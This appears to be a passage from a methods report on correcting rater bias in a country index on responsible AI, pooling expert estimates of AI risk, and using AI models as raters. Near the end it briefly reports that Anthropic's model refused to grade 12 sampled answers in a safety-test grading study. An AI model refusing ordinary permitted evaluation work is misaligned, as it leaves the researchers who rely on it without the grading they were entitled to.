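$$60 = 70 - 10 = 55 + 5$$

If a different researcher scores each country, there are 135 scores from which to estimate 270 unknowns, a level of quality for each country and a level of severity for each researcher. These can't be calculated without further information.

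Asking more questions doesn't correct for a strict or lenient researcher. A strict researcher who scores every topic 10 points too low will produce an average that is 10 points too low, whether there are 20 topics or 2,000. The index's 68,138 data points give a detailed picture of each country, but they don't show whether a low score reflects the country or the researcher who described it.

*What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) combined opinion surveys from 155 countries and had the same problem. Most questions on social liberalism had appeared in only one survey programme, so there was no way to tell whether that programme's respondents were more liberal or its questions were easier to agree with. When the researchers tried to give each programme its own baseline, their software could not fit the model.

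The safest option is for the software to return no corrected scores. Other programs will substitute an assumption for the missing information and return corrected scores anyway. If the assumption is that all researchers are equally strict, the corrected ranking will be identical to the original.

The published uncertainty around each country's rank doesn't account for strict or lenient researchers either. An audit of the index recalculated the ranking with different weights and formulas, but always used the same researchers' answers. South Africa, ranked 77th, has a published interval from 48th to 79th. Norway's interval includes only first place because it came first under every formula, but it might not have come first with a different researcher.

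### Three ways to link the raters

Some researchers score a second country as well as their own, and these extra scores are called bridge ratings. If the researchers for Ghana and Kenya both score Kenya, the difference between their scores is an estimate of how much stricter one is than the other. Analysts can use that estimate to adjust Ghana's score.

The links have to connect every researcher, directly or through others, and comparisons through long chains are unreliable. Suppose each of the 135 researchers also scores one neighbouring country, so that the links form a ring. Researchers on opposite sides of the ring can be compared only through dozens of others, and each link adds error. The estimated difference in severity between two such researchers would be about six times as uncertain as if all 135 had scored the same extra country instead.

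With **common items**, every researcher scores the same document or country. The index could have used the European Union's AI Act, which applies in all 21 EU countries the index covers. But Adams and colleagues explain that one researcher led the assessment of EU law and the others discussed it until they agreed on an answer. This stops the same law from getting different scores in France and Spain, but it also means the scores can't be used to tell who is strict. If the 21 researchers had each scored the law alone before discussing it, the organisers would have had both a common answer and an estimate of each person's strictness.

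**Anchoring vignettes** are short descriptions of invented cases that every researcher scores. One might read: "The government has published a draft AI law. It held a public consultation two years ago and has announced nothing since. The draft covers companies but does not mention public agencies." Everyone has the same facts, so differences in the scores must come from how people read the rubric or use the scale. Vignettes also take much less work than bridge ratings, because a researcher can score ten in an afternoon and doesn't need to read another country's language.

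One shared item can reverse a ranking. Suppose the researchers for countries A, B and C each score their own country and the same vignette:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's score for own country | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Same researcher's score for the vignette | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Difference from the average vignette score of 60 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Corrected score for own country | 50 | 55 | 60 |

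Country A came first and now comes last. Its researcher seems to be lenient, and C's seems to be strict. (This corrects only for differences among the three. If all of them are 10 points too lenient, the vignette won't show it unless somebody has established what the correct score is.)

### When a correction makes scores worse

The reversal depends on a single vignette, and the researcher for A might have given it a 70 for some other reason, such as misreading a sentence. Suppose researchers' severity has a standard deviation of 5 points, and each vignette score also has a random error of 10. Subtracting the apparent severity removes the first error but adds the second. With a large panel, the typical error left in a country's score would be:

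| Vignettes scored | No correction | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

With one vignette, a full correction doubles the error. A partial correction multiplies each researcher's apparent severity by

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2/m}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of severity, $\sigma_v$ is the random error in one vignette score, and $m$ is the number of vignettes. The fraction is 0.2 for one vignette, 0.5 for four and 0.8 for sixteen.

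In the three-country example, a partial correction based on one vignette gives A 58, B 55 and C 52, which leaves the original ranking unchanged. If the researchers differed by the same amounts across four vignettes, all three countries would tie at 55. The ranking would reverse only with more than four vignettes.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Real ratings have more complications. Some questions are harder to score well on than others, and the step from 1 to 2 on a scale may be bigger than the step from 2 to 3. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which examiners use to adjust marks for strict and lenient markers, estimates all of this at once:

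$$\ln\left(\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}\right) = \theta_n - \delta_i - s_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log of the odds that rater $j$ gives country $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on question $i$. $\theta_n$ is the country's quality, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the question, $s_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from $k-1$ to $k$.

Suppose $\theta_n$ is 1 and the other terms are 0. The odds are then $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, so a rater choosing between the two scores picks the higher one 73% of the time. For a rater who is one unit stricter, the right side becomes 0 and the chance falls to 50%. Fitting the model means finding the values that best explain many such choices.

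The model has the same limitation as the simple arithmetic. If a rater has scored only one country, and nobody else has scored that country, $\theta_n$ and $s_j$ appear in the data only as the difference $\theta_n - s_j$, so adding 3 to both leaves every probability unchanged.

### How V-Dem does it

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has the most developed system for correcting country ratings. About 4,000 country experts answer its surveys, which cover more than 200 countries and other political units (*Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion*, 2024). V-Dem aims for at least five experts on each question for each country. Experts typically rate something like media censorship by choosing a level, such as "low", "intermediate" or "high" (*The principal components of electoral regimes*, 2024).

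V-Dem's model assumes that each expert sees the country's true level with some error, then picks the level on the scale that seems to fit. The probability that expert $j$ gives country $n$ a score of $k$ is

$$P(y_{nj} = k) = \Phi(\gamma_{jk} - \beta_j z_n) - \Phi(\gamma_{j(k-1)} - \beta_j z_n)$$

$\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and $z_n$ is the country's true level. The $\gamma$ terms are the expert's *thresholds*, the points where they switch from one score to the next. In the Rasch model above, a strict rater is equally strict at every step. V-Dem's thresholds can also represent an expert who gives "intermediate" easily but hardly ever gives "high".

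$\beta_j$ is the expert's reliability. Suppose an expert's threshold between "low" and "intermediate" is 0, and a country's true level is 1. An expert with a $\beta_j$ of 2 will put the country above the threshold 98% of the time, but one with a $\beta_j$ of 0.5 will do so only 69% of the time. If an expert's answers correlate only weakly with the other experts' answers, the model estimates a low $\beta_j$ and gives those answers less weight.

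Five experts per country don't solve the identification problem, because if all five share a lenient standard, their country looks better than it is. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate other countries and uses anchoring vignettes. Its model also treats experts' thresholds as similar unless there is evidence that they differ, which has much the same effect as the partial correction above.

In 2018 the political scientists Kyle Marquardt and Daniel Pemstein, who work with V-Dem, compared models of this kind with simple averages, using real and simulated V-Dem ratings. The models did better when experts differed in reliability and in how they used the scale, and generally still performed well when experts didn't differ. This is good evidence for using such a model where several experts rate each country, but it doesn't support using one where each country has a single rater.

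V-Dem also publishes the uncertainty in each country's score, which other researchers can use. *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (2026) estimates the reliability of V-Dem's main index of electoral democracy at 0.90 after removing country and year averages, so measurement error made up about a tenth of the remaining variation. That figure relies on V-Dem's own estimates of its errors. It also wouldn't reflect a steady leniency shared by one country's experts, because removing the country's average removes that leniency too.

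(The Global Index on Responsible AI already benefits from this work. Two of the outside datasets in its scores, on egalitarian democracy and on civil society's ability to hold governments to account, come from V-Dem.)

### Objections to correcting scores

Overlap between language groups would be the most useful, but it is hard to arrange because the index's researchers read laws and policies in their original languages. A researcher from Uruguay could easily score Chile, but few people could score both Chile and Viet Nam. Bridge ratings would therefore tend to connect countries within a language group and leave only weak links between groups.

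The simplest models also give each rater a single severity for all topics. But a lawyer might be strict about legislation and lenient about training programmes. If the only shared item is a law, the model will treat the lawyer as strict on everything and raise the scores of the country the lawyer rates on every topic, including those where the scores were already too high. Analysts can estimate a separate severity for each topic, but then they need shared items on each one.

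The hardest problem is distinguishing leniency from local knowledge. Suppose a local researcher gives a country 60 because she knows that ministries follow a circular that isn't formally binding, while a bridge rater from abroad gives it 50. If the two have scored nothing else in common, the model treats the 10-point difference as leniency. The comparison between their two countries then depends entirely on the bridge rater's scores, even though local researchers were hired for their knowledge.

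Vignettes avoid the problem of local knowledge because they describe invented countries. But a researcher who scores invented governments fairly may still be too lenient or too harsh with their own. Correcting ratings with vignettes assumes that people use the scale the same way for their own country as for invented ones.

Organisers who rely on discussion instead of a model have to decide who gets the final say. The IU Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *2025 Methodology* (2025) describes the process for an index of how easy countries make it to give to charity. The school compares each country expert's answers with desk research and, where possible, with other experts' scores. Regional reviewers then discuss the results, but the country experts give final approval. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, a central team makes the last check, which protects better against local leniency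 but gives less protection to local knowledge.

### What an index with one researcher per country can do

The easiest improvement would be to add vignettes to the training that every researcher already attends, and to have researchers score them alone before any discussion. About ten vignettes, spread across the index's five areas, would be enough for a cautious, partial correction and would show which questions researchers interpret differently.

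Regional supervisors could also review some of each other's questionnaires. In the first edition, the Georgian organisation IDFI was responsible for 12 countries from Armenia to Uzbekistan, according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI*, while LIRNEasia supervised another 15. If each had reviewed three of the other's questionnaires without seeing the other's decisions, the organisers could have estimated whether one supervisor was stricter.

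The organisers' system already records every comment, revision and request for correction, so they could publish how often reviewers changed researchers' answers, and in which direction. A reviewer who lowers scores in nearly every country is probably applying a different standard from one who never lowers them, though these figures wouldn't measure independent agreement.

A second researcher could independently score a random sample of countries. For 27 countries, at the rates in the 2025 call, this would cost between $27,000 and $81,000 in fees. The differences between the pairs of scores would show how far a score typically depends on who did the research. If that error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin on the gap between two countries would be

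$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 2 \approx 5.5$$

points. Jordan, in 49th place, could not then be reliably separated from any country between 38th and 64th. With only 27 pairs, the estimate of 2 points would itself be rough, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.7.

The sample would give every country a realistic margin of error, but it wouldn't show which of the other 108 researchers were strict. Their scores would stay uncorrected, with a warning added.

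An index can measure change more reliably than levels if the same researcher rates the country in each edition. If that researcher is always 10 points too strict, a country that deserves 50 in one edition and 58 in the next will get 40 and 48, which still shows the correct rise of 8 points.

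## Weighting and combining probability estimates

Panels that estimate probabilities have an advantage over country researchers because several experts usually answer the same question. But someone still has to combine their answers into one number, and the method they choose can determine whether a risk looks urgent.

### Five experts and a 10% line

Suppose a government has promised to act on any AI risk with more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Five experts put the chance for one risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%.

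| Rule | Result | Above 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.2% | Yes |
| Median | 5% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5 | 0.6% | No |

For the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds:

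$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \qquad p_{pooled} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar{L}}}$$

The five log-odds are −6.91, −4.60, −2.94, −2.20 and −0.41. They average −3.41, which converts to a probability of 3.2%. *Extremizing* means multiplying that average by a number above 1 before converting it, which pushes the result away from 50%. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −5.11, or 0.6%.

Using odds avoids a problem with taking the geometric mean of plain probabilities, which is that the results for an event and its not happening may not add up to 100%. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.0995. Two experts who give an event those probabilities also give 0.99 and 0.01 to its not happening, so the rule would assign about 10% to each outcome. With odds, both come out at 50%.

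The rules also respond to different experts:

| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 11.2% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Highest rises from 40% to 80% | 19.2% | 5% | 4.5% |

The most worried expert's estimate accounts for 8 of the mean's 11.2 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds depends heavily on whether the least worried expert answers, say, one in a thousand or one in a million, and few people have a clear sense of the difference.

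The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five has the right view and nobody knows which, the mean is correct, because each view has a one-in-five chance of being right. If all five are judging the same evidence and misjudge its strength by varying amounts, averaging the log-odds makes more sense. The median limits the effect of a single extreme answer, but it would stay at 5% even if the two most worried experts both said 99%.

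Saeri and colleagues used the mean. Their experts' answers were so skewed that fewer than 18 of the 24 risks would probably have reached 10% under either of the other rules.

### Letting experts revise their answers

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Between rounds of anonymous estimates, a facilitator circulates a summary of where the experts agree and why the outliers differ. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds typically take three to four months. For a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

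The *IDEA protocol* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a variant with open discussion. Experts study the question and make a private first estimate. They then compare answers and reasons with a facilitator present, to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a private second estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

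For each quantity, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), this reduces overconfidence. An expert might say "between 20% and 50%, and I'm 70% sure of that", which is easier than finding a range they are exactly 90% sure of.

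Experts usually move closer together after feedback, but that doesn't make the panel more accurate. Suppose each of the five experts learns that the mean is 11.2% and moves halfway towards it. Their answers become 5.7%, 6.1%, 8.1%, 10.6% and 25.6%. The spread has halved, but the mean and its error are unchanged. The median has risen from 5% to 8.1%, and the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 9.7%, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

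Feedback improves a panel's average only if the experts furthest from the truth move more than the others. Some evidence suggests that they do. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi panels with the simple average of estimates from people who had not exchanged views. The Delphi panels were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. But many of those experiments had students answer general-knowledge questions, which is very different from having specialists estimate an unprecedented harm.

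SaferAI's first elicitation study shows how narrowing can mislead. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol to ask cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create malware with an AI model's help. They told the experts the chance without AI was 25%. The experts then saw five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a test for AI models, and assumed for each one that it was the hardest the model could solve.

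Two groups discussed the puzzles separately. On the fourth, their estimates were:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

After discussion, the range within Group A shrank from 20 points to 5, and Group B reached complete agreement. But the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Anyone who saw only one group's estimates would have thought discussion had nearly settled the question.

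Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought tidy puzzles were a poor guide to real malware work, which involves many connected problems. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 points across the five puzzles.

Discussion can still correct misunderstandings. On the first and easiest puzzle, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30%, close to everyone else's. The researchers cite earlier evidence that discussion makes answers more accurate, but they couldn't test this themselves, because nobody knows the correct probabilities.

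### Weighting experts by their record

Organisers can also test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known way to do this is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Experts answer the questions of interest along with some *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, used seed questions about past changes in food prices and questions of interest about future ones.

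Experts answer each question with three numbers. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. Over many questions, the truth should therefore fall into the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If $p_i$ are those expected shares, $s_i$ are the shares observed over $N$ seed questions, and $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, the *calibration score* is

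$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The *information score*, $I$, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with the full span of the panel's answers. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless calibration falls below a cutoff $\alpha$:

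$$w = \begin{cases} C \times I & \text{if } C \geq \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the combined panel its best score on the seed questions.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions, and the second has an information score twice as high:

| | Truth in each of the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Share of weight with no cutoff |
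|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Expert 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2 | 0.4% |

The second expert's 90% ranges missed the true value six times out of ten, when they should have missed it about once. Narrow ranges can't make up for that, because calibration scores vary much more than information scores.

Such overconfidence is common. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) examined 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts had a calibration score above 0.05, the conventional cutoff for rejecting a hypothesis.

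### Do the weights help?

In early tests, the classical model's weighted combinations beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that those tests used the model's own score and the same seed questions that had set the weights.

Colson and Cooke therefore used *cross-validation*. They set the weights using 80% of a study's seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

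Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges. Its average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so 0.43 is respectable, but someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights. The test also used the classical model's own way of trading calibration against information.

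Performance weighting also did better on a separate measure. In an analysis of 62 older studies that Colson and Cooke describe, its middle estimate was closer to the truth than that of equal weighting in 74% of 75 million test predictions. These predictions come from repeatedly splitting the same studies, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Other researchers found weaker results when they removed one seed question at a time. The decision analyst Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. A later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference.

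Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two experts deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and the forecast for heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the removed tail, an outcome it gives only a 32% chance. The objection seems right, but the example also shows how much the weights can depend on a single question.

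In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the experts' weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the questions used. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites earlier work by Bolger and Rowe for the related point that equal weighting avoids uncertainty in the weights.

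Experts do seem to differ in skill, though. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel to see how much experts would differ by luck alone. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if experts did not differ in skill.

The choice of weights may matter more when some experts are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to AI models answering questions. Equal weights were competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights became more useful when unreliable models were added to the panel.

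Organisers can get much of the benefit without performance weights by asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions equally. In the data from the 49 studies, the typical error of a plain average of experts' middle estimates was 1.46 times that of the middle of the equally weighted combination, and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted version. Performance weights therefore reduced the typical error by only about a further 12%.

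The proper way to combine experts' ranges is to average the probabilities they assign, not the end points. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the probabilities keeps both ranges as possibilities. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and contains no value that either considers likely.

### When to go beyond the average

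Extremizing became popular through forecasting tournaments. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament on questions about world events, most of which had an answer within months. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, combined forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Its best formulas gave more weight to forecasters with good records and to recent forecasts, then extremized the result.

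The justification is that each forecaster may know something the others don't. Suppose five forecasters all start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that doubles the odds of an event. Each then forecasts 67%, so their average is also 67%. But someone who had all five clues would put the odds at $2^5$, or 32 to 1, which is 97%. Multiplying the average log-odds by five gives the same answer.

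If all five found the same clue, 67% was already correct, and extremizing would make the panel badly overconfident. Experts on AI risk are probably closer to this case, because they read many of the same reports and know the same arguments. A Delphi study also has them share their reasons, and the more they share, the less extremizing their final answers need.

Extremizing can even push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the five forecasters had started at 1%, perhaps because similar events are rare. After one clue each, they all say about 2%. With all five clues the correct answer would be 24%, but extremizing by 1.5 in the usual way gives 0.3%. It treats 2% as evidence against the event, when every forecaster has found evidence for it. A better formula measures the distance from the starting point:

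$$L = L_0 + a(\bar{L} - L_0)$$

$L_0$ is the log-odds before anyone saw evidence, and $a$ is the extremizing factor. The usual method assumes that $L_0$ is 0, which is a probability of 50%. If the experts in the 10% example had started from 1%, a factor of 1.5 would give 5.6% instead of 0.6%. A factor of 2.1 would give 10.9%, and the government would have to act.

Researchers can use a tournament with hundreds of resolved questions to find the extremizing factor that works best. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, and experts also disagree on the starting point, so an extremized estimate of that risk depends on guesses for both the factor and the starting point.

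In 2021 Ville Satopää and three colleagues used the Good Judgment data to divide forecasting error into bias, information and noise. In their model, an event happens if the sum of all the relevant signals in the world is above zero, and each forecaster perceives part of that sum. *Information* is how closely a forecaster's impression follows the true sum. *Noise* is variation in the impression unrelated to the event, and *bias* is a steady shift up or down.

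Training forecasters, putting them in teams and selecting the best performers each improved accuracy, partly by reducing noise. This is encouraging for large panels, because averaging also reduces independent noise, though it does not remove a shared bias. Extremizing, which moves the average closer to 0% or 100%, compensates for information being scattered among forecasters, but it also magnifies any bias and noise left in the average.

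### Estimates of AI misuse

These methods are starting to matter for regulation. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. The report, which followed a workshop with 22 experts, lists how to elicit estimates and how to validate models among the open questions.

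SaferAI has the most detailed attempt so far. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

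An attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one worked. They do this for AI models at several levels of ability, using Cybench and another hacking test to describe each level.

An IDEA study takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for a two-round study, and nine took part. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds. The experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert per round. AI models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

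Murray and colleagues gave the nine experts equal weight. To combine their answers, they had a computer repeatedly pick one expert at random, draw a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiply the values. Disagreements between experts can build up across factors. If one expert is 1.5 times as high as another on each of ten factors, the first expert's product is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times the second's. Mixing factors from different experts would hide much of that gap.

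The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The resulting distribution of total harm was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. As in the example with the 10% line, reporting the median would have given a considerably lower figure.

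The experts revised their estimates towards one another's between rounds. The spread within the panel fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55, on Lorenz and Fritz's measure.

Many of the experts didn't seem to widen their ranges when they disagreed with the rest of the panel. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less certain, so Murray and colleagues checked whether outlying guesses came with wider ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. With only nine people on the panel, a slip like that can noticeably change the result.

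The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They see more value in publishing each estimate so that other experts can point to the step they dispute. That seems right, since two people who disagree about a ten-factor model can at least find out whether they differ about criminals' skills or the size of ransoms.

### What near-term questions can test

SaferAI could also test its experts with seed questions, such as how many ransomware groups were active last year, what the median ransom was, or how many Cybench puzzles a newly released model solved. Ten such questions would add little to the 50 sets of estimates each expert already provides, and the answers would show which experts give ranges that are far too narrow.

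The questions would have to be varied. An expert who underestimates AI progress will get every question about AI test scores wrong in the same direction, and the classical model would count those as separate mistakes. A common rule of thumb is that $N$ questions with errors correlated at $\rho$ are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten questions are worth only 2.7. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this problem.

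SaferAI can't use even good seed questions to check the estimates it needs most. As Lorenz and Fritz explain, an estimate of how likely a certain kind of attacker is to succeed under stated assumptions never turns out to be right or wrong. A single successful attack is compatible with either a 10% or a 60% chance of success.

The absence of a catastrophe by 2030 would be only weak evidence about which experts were right. Suppose the government starts with 20% confidence in each of its five experts, and 2030 passes without a catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in the expert who said 0.1% should rise to 22.5%, and its confidence in the expert who said 40% should fall to 13.5%. These changes are too small to justify ignoring either expert.

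The remaining option is to assume that experts who do well on near-term questions also judge catastrophes well. The classical model makes a similar assumption. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely observe the answers to the questions of interest, so nearly all the evidence for the model shows that skill on some seed questions carries over to others. That evidence is a reasonable basis for weighting experts on next year's food prices, but a much weaker one for AI catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk.

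Seed questions are therefore better for identifying overconfident experts than for choosing between worried and sceptical ones. For the risk itself, a panel could publish every expert's estimate along with the results of several pooling rules. Whichever pooling rule it used, the government in the example would then know that two of its five experts put the risk at 10% or more.

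## Using AI models as raters

One AI model could score all 135 countries in an index, a job too large for any one researcher. It would score every country in the same way, so differences between researchers would no longer affect the ranking. But this consistency would be of little use if the model's scores were systematically wrong.

To use a model as a rater, organisers give it the evidence, such as a law or a company's safety policy, along with the rubric and a prompt that explains the task. The model returns a score and its reasons. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) recommends using a scale with few, clearly described levels and having the model work through the rubric before it chooses a score. Organisers should compare the model's scores with experts' scores, have it score the same items twice, and check whether long or confident text earns higher scores than it should.

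### What to compare a model with

Suppose a model and an expert have a kappa of 0.6. The model does about as well as another expert would if two experts also reach 0.6 with each other, but much worse if they reach 0.9. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives people and models the same written instructions so that the two kinds of agreement are comparable.

Even this comparison can make the model look better than it is. Hou and colleagues built an AI system to audit their 75 packages for medical research. Its scores had an ICC of 0.449 with the average of two experts, whose own scores had an ICC of 0.300 with each other. But an average is less noisy than one expert's scores. A third expert no more reliable than the first two would have an ICC of about 0.36 with their average, which is within the system's 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.61. On the 15 packages for academic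 writing, the system's ICC was −0.567, so it tended to give high scores to packages the experts scored low.

Choosing test cases according to a model's own labels can inflate agreement. *The As-If Machine* (2026) chose some of the survey answers in its test this way. On 100 answers drawn at random, two people had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, and the model had kappas of 0.71 and 0.66 with those same two people.

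### Tests on laws, policies and safety

The Global Data Barometer, an index of how governments manage and publish data, ran a pilot in mid-2025. Its team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the data protection laws of 34 countries and questions that human researchers had already answered. The model's answers matched the researchers' answers 61.8% of the time on average.

The model did well on rights that a law states explicitly, such as data portability. It did poorly on subjects like group privacy, where the reader often has to infer the answer from general provisions. Some mismatches were the researchers' mistakes, because they had overlooked clauses in long documents that the model found. The pilot gives no match rate for two human researchers, so it is unclear how far below human agreement 61.8% is.

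AI agents that had to find the evidence themselves had more trouble. In a case study of Brazil, their answers differed from the researcher's on 2 of 12 questions about data protection and 17 of 25 about land records. For one question, an agent that had no way to click an "API Access" button took the button's label as proof that the public could download the data in bulk.

Those models are now well over a year old. A newer test, *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), had five models compare AI policy documents and rate their similarity from 0 to 5 on each of 15 topics. Three AI safety researchers rated two of the document pairs. The models' ratings differed from the experts' by 1 to 2 points on average, while the experts' published scores differ from one another by 0.78. The choice of model also affected the results more than the choice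 of expert did.

This test probably understates what AI raters can do. The prompt had no detailed rubric, and all five models were well behind the best available. The experts also worked from AI-written summaries, which may have helped them agree.

AI raters did much better when the models were stronger and the questions were narrower. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to grade other AI models' answers in safety tests. On 95 of those answers, agreement between two human raters had a kappa of 0.82, and the AI graders' agreement with the human raters had kappas of 0.78 and 0.79. The AI graders were weakest on manipulation, with kappas of 0.66 and 0.71, compared with 0.79 between the human raters. Anthropic's model also refused to grade 12 of the sampled answers.

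The most detailed comparison is from November 2026. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested how AI models that control robots respond to hazards. Two experts and five AI judges marked 400 responses as pass or fail. The experts had a kappa of 0.98 with each other. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best judge, with 0.87 on responses to single images and 0.86 on responses to image sequences. Qwen3.8-Flash was the worst, with 0.71 and 0.70. For single images, the kappas on each part of a response were:

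| Part of the response | Two experts | GPT-5 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the hazard | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Proposes a suitable next action | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Asks the right clarifying question | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Sets the necessary safety constraints | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The models' agreement figures compare their ratings with the verdict the two experts agreed on. The most worrying mistake in a safety rating is to pass something that should fail. GPT-5 passed 4.5% of the single-image responses that the experts had failed, and Qwen3.8-Flash passed 12.2%.

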